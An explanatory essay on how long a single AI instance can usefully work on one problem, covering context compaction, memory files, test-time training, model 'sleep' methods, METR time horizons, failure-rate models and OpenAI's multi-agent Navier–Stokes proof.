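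When an instance summarizes its work, it has to guess what later work will need. Suppose it proves a lemma for curves with a single spike, but writes in the summary only that it has proved the lemma. After compaction, the instance may apply the lemma to curves with many spikes. It has little reason to check, because the proof is gone and the sentence reads like an established result. The next summary will probably repeat the sentence, along with any conclusions that depend on it. If the instance had left the lemma out of the summary, it might have noticed the gap and proved the lemma again.

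Losses also build up over repeated summaries. If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping a given detail, the detail has a 35% chance of surviving ten summaries (0.9¹⁰). The real chance may be higher, since a detail that seemed important once will often seem important again.

Semenov and Dorofeev add that a summary blurs the links between what an agent observed, what it decided and what it did, and that writing one mid-task takes time and money. They built a rival method, so they have a reason to stress these faults, but the *CompAct-Bench* results also point to harm from incomplete summaries.

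### Memory files

An instance can also write notes to files that outlast its context. At the end of an episode, it records its results, open questions and failed attempts. The next instance first reads a short index of the longer files and opens those when it needs them. Chatbots that seem to remember a user do something similar. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that Anthropic's Claude stores information from chats in a separate database and looks things up there.

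Saving work to memory files doesn't require discarding any of it. The full proof of a lemma can stay on disk beside a one-line description, so an instance that doubts the lemma can check the proof. The next instance still misses anything the previous one didn't write down, and anything in the files that it doesn't think to look for. An error in a file can also spread further than one in a summary, because every new instance that reads the file may rely on it.

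Letta, a company that builds agents with memory, proposes that agents spend time between sessions improving their notes. They could look for contradictions, for example, or draw a general lesson from several similar experiences. This is about as close as text comes to memory consolidation. The model can introduce new errors as it edits, but anyone who keeps old versions of the files can undo them.

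### Removing old text selectively

Semenov and Dorofeev's own method, Context Window Lifecycle, deletes old text by fixed rules without having a model summarise it. As the agent works, it labels stretches of reading and searching as explorations, and stretches in which it changes something as actions. For each action, it names the explorations the action relied on. After each exploration, it writes a short description of what it learned.

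Suppose the limit is 80,000 tokens and the context has reached 86,000. The program finds the oldest finished action, a bug fix, and deletes 2,000 tokens of search results from it, then 5,000 tokens of file contents and command output. The context is now at 79,000 tokens, so the program stops. If it needed more room, it would delete the rest of the bug fix. It can delete an exploration only after deleting every action that relied on that exploration, and it never deletes the user's messages.

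Deleting actions first makes sense in programming, because the repaired code is still on disk. But much of the work in mathematics changes nothing outside the context, so after a failed proof the instance would have to save the reason it failed.

Fixed rules can't introduce a false statement, although the agent's own descriptions of its explorations could contain one. The method also depends on accurate labels. If the agent doesn't record that an action relied on an exploration, the program may delete the exploration too early. With a tighter limit of about 50,000 tokens, the agent was just as accurate but took up to twice as long, because it had to reexamine code.

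### Eighty-nine tasks in one session

Semenov and Dorofeev tested their method with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on four sets of programming and command-line tasks. They had one session work through a whole set in order, with a limit of 80,000 tokens. For comparison, they gave each task its own fresh session.

| Set of tasks | One long session | A fresh session for each task |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (89 tasks) | 68.25% | 68.40% |
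| SWE Bench Lite (50 tasks) | 43.00% | 40.00% |
| Recovery Bench | 66.80% | 69.75% |
| LongCLI Bench | 20.00% | 20.00% |

These are averages over three to five runs, and the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. On Terminal Bench, the session processed more than 80 million tokens without a measurable loss of accuracy. That total may overstate how much new thinking the agent did, because an agent usually rereads its context at every step. If each rereading counts, 80 million tokens is about 1,000 steps with a full context of 80,000 tokens, or roughly 11 steps per task.

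More importantly, the tasks were independent. The fresh sessions had no record of the earlier tasks and did equally well, so the long session didn't need that record either. Given the evidence of context rot, it is useful to know that a long history of finished work need not hurt an agent's performance, but the result doesn't show that the agent can build on that history.

Errors also matter more when each step depends on the ones before. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each of 89 separate tasks right, it will fail about one of them on average. If those tasks are instead steps in a single proof, the chance of getting them all right is 0.99⁸⁹, or about 41%, unless someone finds and repairs the mistakes.

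Semenov and Dorofeev also compared selective removal with compaction on tasks that build on one another. In the longest sequence, the agent had to add a function to the Linux kernel, make its output available in another part of the system, build the kernel, and test everything in an emulator. After the first task, the compaction summary described what the new function did but left out details needed to connect it to the rest, so the agent had to study the code again to finish the second task. With selective removal, the agent still had those details. But both versions struggled in the emulator, and the one with selective removal got stuck in a loop until a person helped. On two other software projects, both versions completed every task. Each method had only one run per project, and the longest sequence had only four tasks, so this is weak evidence about long lines of thought.

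### Training on the context itself

In test-time training, a model changes some of its weights while it reads. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built models with up to 3 billion weights that can look back directly at only the last 8,000 tokens. To carry information further, the model trains on the text it is reading. After every 1,000 tokens, it applies the rule

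W ← W − η × (average of ∇L over those tokens)

This is the rule from the penguin example, with L now measuring how badly the model predicted each next token. The rule changes only certain layers in the last quarter of the network, and each has a fixed layer beside it to protect what the model learned in its original training.

The starting weights need preparation too. During the original training, Tandon and colleagues let the model update itself on many practice texts, then adjusted the starting weights so that it would predict well after such updates. In a small experiment without this preparation, the updates helped only slightly.

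With 128,000 tokens of context, the largest model predicted text slightly better than an ordinary model that could look back at all of it, and ran 2.7 times as fast. But it found a passkey hidden in a text of that length only 6% of the time, compared with 99% for the ordinary model. Tandon and colleagues compare their method to human memory, since years after a lecture people may still have the intuition but not remember the lecturer's first word. A model like this might learn how the spikes tend to behave but lose the exact constant in an estimate. In these experiments, the model started each new text from the same weights, so it carried nothing over from earlier texts.

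### Weights that change at different speeds

An ordinary model has a context that changes with every token and weights that stay fixed, with nothing in between. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes a design called Hope, which fills this gap with several blocks of weights that update at different rates as the model reads. The blocks that update less often keep what they have learned for longer.

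They converted existing models with 3 and 8 billion weights to this design and tested whether learning one thing made them forget another. The models learned two new languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in their context and then translated phrases into English. An ordinary model did well when it learned only one of the languages. When it learned both, one after the other, it lost most of what it had gained. A version with three extra levels of memory learned both in sequence and translated almost as well as the ordinary model had with one language at a time.

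Like test-time training, Hope is weaker at exact recall when it replaces ordinary attention. On one recall test it scored 41.9, compared with 67.3 for a standard model. A version that kept ordinary attention alongside the changing weights found hidden items in long texts about as well as a standard model. The two kinds of memory can evidently work together, with attention for exact details and the weights for what the model learns more slowly.

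### A sleep phase for models

Google Research's blog post *The sleep framework* (27 October 2026) presents the next step in this work, and *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in detail. When a fast block is about to update and might lose what it has stored, the model stops taking in new text and goes through two stages.

The first stage, memory consolidation, adds a small set of new weights to a slower block. The program then trains a student version of the model to give the same predictions as a teacher version, using text that the two versions generate. The teacher is the model before the update, and the student has the updated fast block and the new weights. Only the new weights change during this training, so they have to take over what the fast block is losing, and the training cannot overwrite older knowledge.

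In the second stage, called dreaming, the model writes training text about material it has recently read. The program selects some of these texts and trains a separate copy of the model on each. If a copy does better on a test, the model receives a reward for writing that text. Over time, the model learns to write texts that are useful to train on. Unlike biological replay, this process trains the model on text it has made up, which could include its mistakes.

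One experiment tested whether a model could answer questions about passages no longer in its context. The table includes SEAL, an earlier method that also trains a model on text it has written for itself.

| Training | Correct after one passage | Correct after 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
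| Full sleep method | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from dreaming, which fits the finding by Lampinen and colleagues that fine-tuning works much better when the data include inferences a model has drawn from the material. Dreaming builds on SEAL, and the full method beats SEAL by only two or three points. Even after sleep, the model answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

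The evidence on forgetting is more encouraging. Behrouz and colleagues repeated the language test with the consolidation stage added. The version with the most stages again kept nearly all of its ability in both languages, while ordinary fine-tuning caused catastrophic forgetting of at least one. But two languages and 200 passages are far from three years of work on one problem, in which later ideas depend on earlier ones. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion weights.

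### Whether any leading model learns this way

As far as is publicly known, no frontier model in use learns from its own work by changing its weights. Transformer reported in early 2026 that developers freeze a frontier model's weights when they release it, and Google Research still described deployed models as "largely static" that October.

Letta mentions one partial exception, a model that completes short pieces of code in the programming tool Cursor. It keeps learning from users' feedback, but all users share the same updated model, so no instance learns from its own project.

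There are practical reasons to keep the weights fixed. A company with millions of users would have to store separate weights for each one or risk mixing their private data. Careless updates could also damage the model's existing abilities, and malicious users could teach it to behave badly.

### Is text enough?

Letta argues that an agent consists of its weights and its context, so it can learn by changing either one. If an agent keeps what it learns in written notes, people can read and correct them, restore an earlier version if a change does harm, and give them to a newer model. Changes to the old model's weights would be lost in that switch. Letta has a commercial interest in this view, but it still predicts that agents will eventually move some of their notes into their weights, mainly because long contexts are expensive.

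An instance also doesn't have to reread all its notes each day. It could keep only a 500-token index of each day's notes in view, and these indexes would take 1,000 days to fill half of a million-token window. Developers release new models much more often than every 1,000 days, and each new model could inherit the notes and shorten them. Each project would then benefit from the new model's better weights and keep its details in the notes.

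But an index helps only if the instance recognises which entries matter. After three years, the mathematician can use an idea from her first year as a single chunk and see at once where it applies. An instance has to reread the idea, along with the ideas it depends on, and work out the connections again. It may manage this for ten ideas but fail for a thousand. The files would also lack the judgement that she never put into words. So an instance probably needs weight updates to learn at least part of what people learn on a long project. The evidence is indirect, because the experiments on both approaches have been much shorter than such a project.

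People in the field have also disagreed about how soon models will learn continually. According to Transformer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of this ability a "huge huge problem" in June 2025 and did not expect a solution within a few years. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed several months later. But in August 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

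If Douglas meant that frontier models would update their own weights in ordinary use, Google's late-October description of them as static counts against his prediction. His prediction is much harder to judge if good memory files are satisfying enough. It is too early to judge Patel's forecast, because it covers several years.

Others doubt that the question matters much. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects larger systems to behave as if they learned the way people do, without any special method. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that language models would transform the world even if they never learned continually. He may be right, since much work consists of tasks that take hours or days. But it would still be unclear whether a model with fixed weights could solve a problem that takes a mathematician years.

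## How long one AI instance can usefully work on a problem

An AI instance can run for days if someone pays for it, because software can compact its context whenever it fills. Its running time is a poor measure of what it achieves. Achievement is usually measured by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A task that takes a person ten hours may take a model twenty minutes or all night. When to stop an instance depends instead on its useful duration, the time for which another hour of its work adds more progress than an hour from a fresh instance would. Researchers have measured time horizons in detail but have hardly measured useful duration, so most of the evidence on it is indirect.

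### METR's time horizons

The best-known time horizons come from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR produces them. METR assembled 228 tasks, mostly in software, that a program can score automatically. About four engineers attempted a typical task, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. For the 29% of tasks without valid times, it used an expert's estimate. Each model attempts the tasks several times, and METR fits a curve of the model's success rate against human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which that curve falls to one half, regardless of how long the model itself takes.

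In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warned that it could not reliably measure longer horizons with its existing tasks. Its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about one work week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months.

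A work week is a rough figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimated how far errors in the human times could shift the results. An error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower a horizon by a factor of 2.3, turning 40 hours into 92 or 17. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The figure also applies mainly to tasks with a checkable answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

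### A constant rate of failure

If a model can do one day's work, it might seem able to do two days' work by doing the same thing twice. The philosopher Toby Ord explained why it often can't. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

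S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

where T50 is the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% chance of getting Monday's work right has only a 25% chance of getting both Monday's and Tuesday's right. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of T50 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32 × T50.

The formula worked fairly well for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, which predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. The formula was far off for Claude Opus 4.5, whose 50% horizon on METR's older set of tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes. That predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. The formula predicts a 94% success rate on 27-minute tasks, so the model failed about three times as often as predicted.

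In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis that used a more flexible curve:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

If k is 1, the rate of failure is constant, and if k is below 1, failure becomes less likely as a task goes on. The analysis put k at about 0.6 for most models and 0.37 for people. With a k of 0.6, the predicted 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 is 44 minutes, which is closer to the measured 27 minutes but still well above it. Ord said this model's results puzzled him and noted that the data on any single model are noisy.

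If an instance became less likely to fail the longer it worked, there would be good reason to leave it running once it had survived the first few hours. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curves cannot support this conclusion. Suppose half of all tasks are hard and the other half easy, and that the chance of success halves with every hour of task length for the hard ones but only every ten hours for the easy ones.

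| Length of task | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Average | Prediction from a single constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 93% | 72% | 72% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 87% | 56% | 51% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 76% | 41% | 26% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 57% | 29% | 7% |

The model's failure rate stays constant within each task. Its average success rate across tasks still falls more slowly with task length than a single constant failure rate would predict, because nearly all the long tasks it completes are easy ones. This makes the model appear to become more reliable during long tasks.

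Zhao points out that running each task twice can help separate the two explanations. In this example, both runs of a one-hour task succeed 25% of the time if the task is hard and 87% if it is easy, an average of 56%. Single runs of two-hour tasks also succeed 56% of the time, as they must if the failure rate within each task is constant. The matching single task would be more than twice as long if failure became less likely during a task, and less than twice as long if it became more likely.

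In METR's records of repeated runs, Zhao found no clear evidence that failure becomes less likely for any model. For all five leading models in the older data, the results suggested that it becomes more likely. The newer data were less clear, and the effect disappeared for leading models when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people. These findings depend on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, such as that repeated runs are independent. Even a rising failure rate might mean only that longer tasks get harder for AI faster than they do for people. Checking this would require testing the same task at several lengths.

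The mismatch for Opus 4.5 therefore shows that a model can fail often on short tasks and still complete many long ones, but not that the tenth hour of a run is safer than the first. Some evidence suggests that long runs cause problems of their own. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training them to remember instructions helped. OpenAI gave no figures, but the improvement suggests that training can extend useful duration without a larger context window.

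### Research tasks in real companies

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and an automatic score. A researcher's requests are often vaguer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, estimates how often agents complete, without help, such requests from OpenAI's staff. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

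These tasks show a similar pattern to METR's. If tasks average three hours in the first group and six in the second, a constant rate of failure would lower the success rate from 46% to 21% (0.46²), but the agents succeeded at 35% of the longer tasks. Differences in difficulty could explain this, as in Zhao's argument. Researchers may also give agents only the long tasks that look suitable. The kind of work made a large difference, since agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

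In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that such data undermine forecasts based on METR's horizons. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure allows for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates extrapolated from METR's horizons were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR timed generally skilled programmers, and a specialist in the relevant area might be up to ten times as fast. Even after dividing the estimates by ten to correct for this, they would be three or four times too long.

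Naam is right that benchmark horizons overstate what agents do reliably in a company, but agents can still be useful on tasks longer than 16 minutes. An agent that succeeds at a third of a researcher's day-long tasks saves her a lot of time if she can recognise its failures quickly, but may save her none if she needs half a day to find a mistake.

Mistakes are hardest to recognise in open-ended research, where nobody knows the right answer in advance. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly. The study covered only two papers, and stronger models have since appeared, but the result agrees with METR's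 finding that judgement lags behind execution.

AI can still speed up a long research programme if people supply the judgement. METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the gain came largely from researchers who used AI as an assistant and stayed in control of the work, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

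### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that AI agents had solved a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for the answer.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the work, which began on 1 September after OpenAI heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Clay problems. Some groups of agents tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem, the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It also used its coding agent, Codex,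 to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The proof came about 88 hours after the start.

The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once, and the Navier–Stokes effort produced about 130 billion tokens of output and 2.7 million messages. That averages 13 million tokens and 270 messages per agent. An agent that wrote 13 million tokens would fill a million-token window 13 times with its own output alone, so it would need many rounds of compaction or some other way to carry its work forward. But few agents may have been near this average, because the effort grew from roughly 100 agents to 10,000, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

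If 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, they would have worked a combined 880,000 hours, or about 100 years, but no single agent worked for even four days. OpenAI switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model during the run, so the weights changed, though not because any agent had learned from its own work.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, took much longer to solve a related problem, a version of the Euler problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. According to Willison's (2026) blog post on the announcement, they worked for almost a year, made extensive use of Claude and Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. Unlike the agents, each of them could build up a year's familiarity with the subject. The comparison doesn't show that 88 hours of work by agents can replace a year of human thought, because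 the problems differed, OpenAI used a newer, more capable model, and OpenAI had reason to think from the rumours that such problems were within reach.

A dispute over credit makes the comparison harder still. Buckmaster said he had asked OpenAI whether it trained its model on the Codex sessions containing the pair's drafts and got no answer, though he added that he was not accusing anyone. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before its release, and it recognised the pair's priority on their version of the Euler problem. But it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. If the drafts did influence the weights, which the public statements do not settle, the 88 hours drew on part of the pair's year of work.

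The result itself will probably stand. OpenAI published the proof with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean version does not match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a correct solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

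This case shows that a large group of agents can solve a very hard problem in days if they exchange results and people decide where to direct them. It provides little evidence about how long one instance can usefully work. Nobody has reported giving a single agent the same problem for longer, so it is unknown whether the group needed to be so large.

### One agent and one prompt

A month later OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, in 372 groups of results. These are more informative about single instances, because nearly all of them came from one agent responding to one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. OpenAI says the results include solutions to, or significant progress on, hundreds of open problems.

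If these claims hold up, one instance can sometimes do in hours what specialists had not managed in years. When it does, it has little need for consolidation or a notebook. A model this strong might deal with the mathematician's spikes in an afternoon, so no work would carry over to the next day.

But OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each group of results came from one problem, about 9% of the attempts produced something worth releasing. The three-hour average describes only those successes. The model might have solved some of the other problems in a run ten times as long, and might have made no further progress on others however long it ran, but the release doesn't show which.

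### The cost of handing over

An instance that can't finish within one context has to hand its work to a successor, usually through a summary. The restart model from the programming relay, with tokens in place of minutes, gives a rough idea of how far work can progress this way.

Suppose an instance can process 200,000 tokens before its work deteriorates. Each new instance uses 10,000 tokens on the problem statement and then reads the summary, which grows by two tokens for every 100 tokens of useful work.

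| Episode | Tokens spent on restarting | Useful tokens | Total useful tokens so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10,000 | 190,000 | 190,000 |
| 35th | 104,000 | 96,000 | 4.8 million |
| 100th | 174,000 | 26,000 | 8.2 million |

As in the relay, the total has a limit, which here is 9.5 million tokens. Halving the summary's growth rate doubles this limit, and so does dividing the problem in two if each instance needs to read about only one half. These numbers are invented, but they show that better summaries can extend useful work as much as a larger context window can.

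Errors in handovers also limit how long the work can usefully continue. If each handover has a 2% chance of losing or distorting something essential without anyone noticing, the chance that the work is still sound halves every 34 handovers, just as the chance of success halves repeatedly as tasks get longer in Ord's original model. If a check catches nine out of ten of these errors, the chance halves every 346 handovers instead.

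### Hours, days or months

Being able to check each step does the most to extend how long an AI instance can work usefully on a problem. In formal mathematics, a successor can run the checker on a lemma instead of trusting its predecessor's summary. Tests serve a similar purpose in programming, though a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. Work that people have to judge, such as the choice of a research question, has no comparable check, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

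If a problem divides into parts, a long project may not need any long-running instance. Many instances can each work on a part for a few hours, as the group theorists worked on separate cases of their classification, provided that a person or another instance keeps track of the overall plan. Whoever does this still has to work on the problem from beginning to end, and how long they can work usefully may matter most.

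An AI instance stops making useful progress soonest on problems that require understanding gained through practice, such as the mathematician's sense of which spikes are harmless. Each successor would have to rebuild that sense from a growing record, so working longer adds to the notes without adding much skill.

As of late 2026, a reasonable estimate is that one instance can usefully work for several hours on a hard problem with a checkable answer, and perhaps for a few days if something reliable checks its work at each handover. In open-ended research, a person should probably review the direction each time the instance has done work that would take a human a few hours. None of these cases shows a single instance making progress on one problem for months without help. The estimate could soon be out of date, but if METR's horizon doubled, the useful duration would not necessarily double,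 because a model can complete longer tasks by working faster or making fewer mistakes.

To measure useful duration directly, researchers would give many instances the same hard problem, let some continue, and replace others at set times with fresh instances that read their predecessors' notes. Useful duration would end when the replacements began to make more progress than the instances that continued. Jain and Vedam's coding experiments were a small step toward this, but their runs lasted at most 60 model calls.
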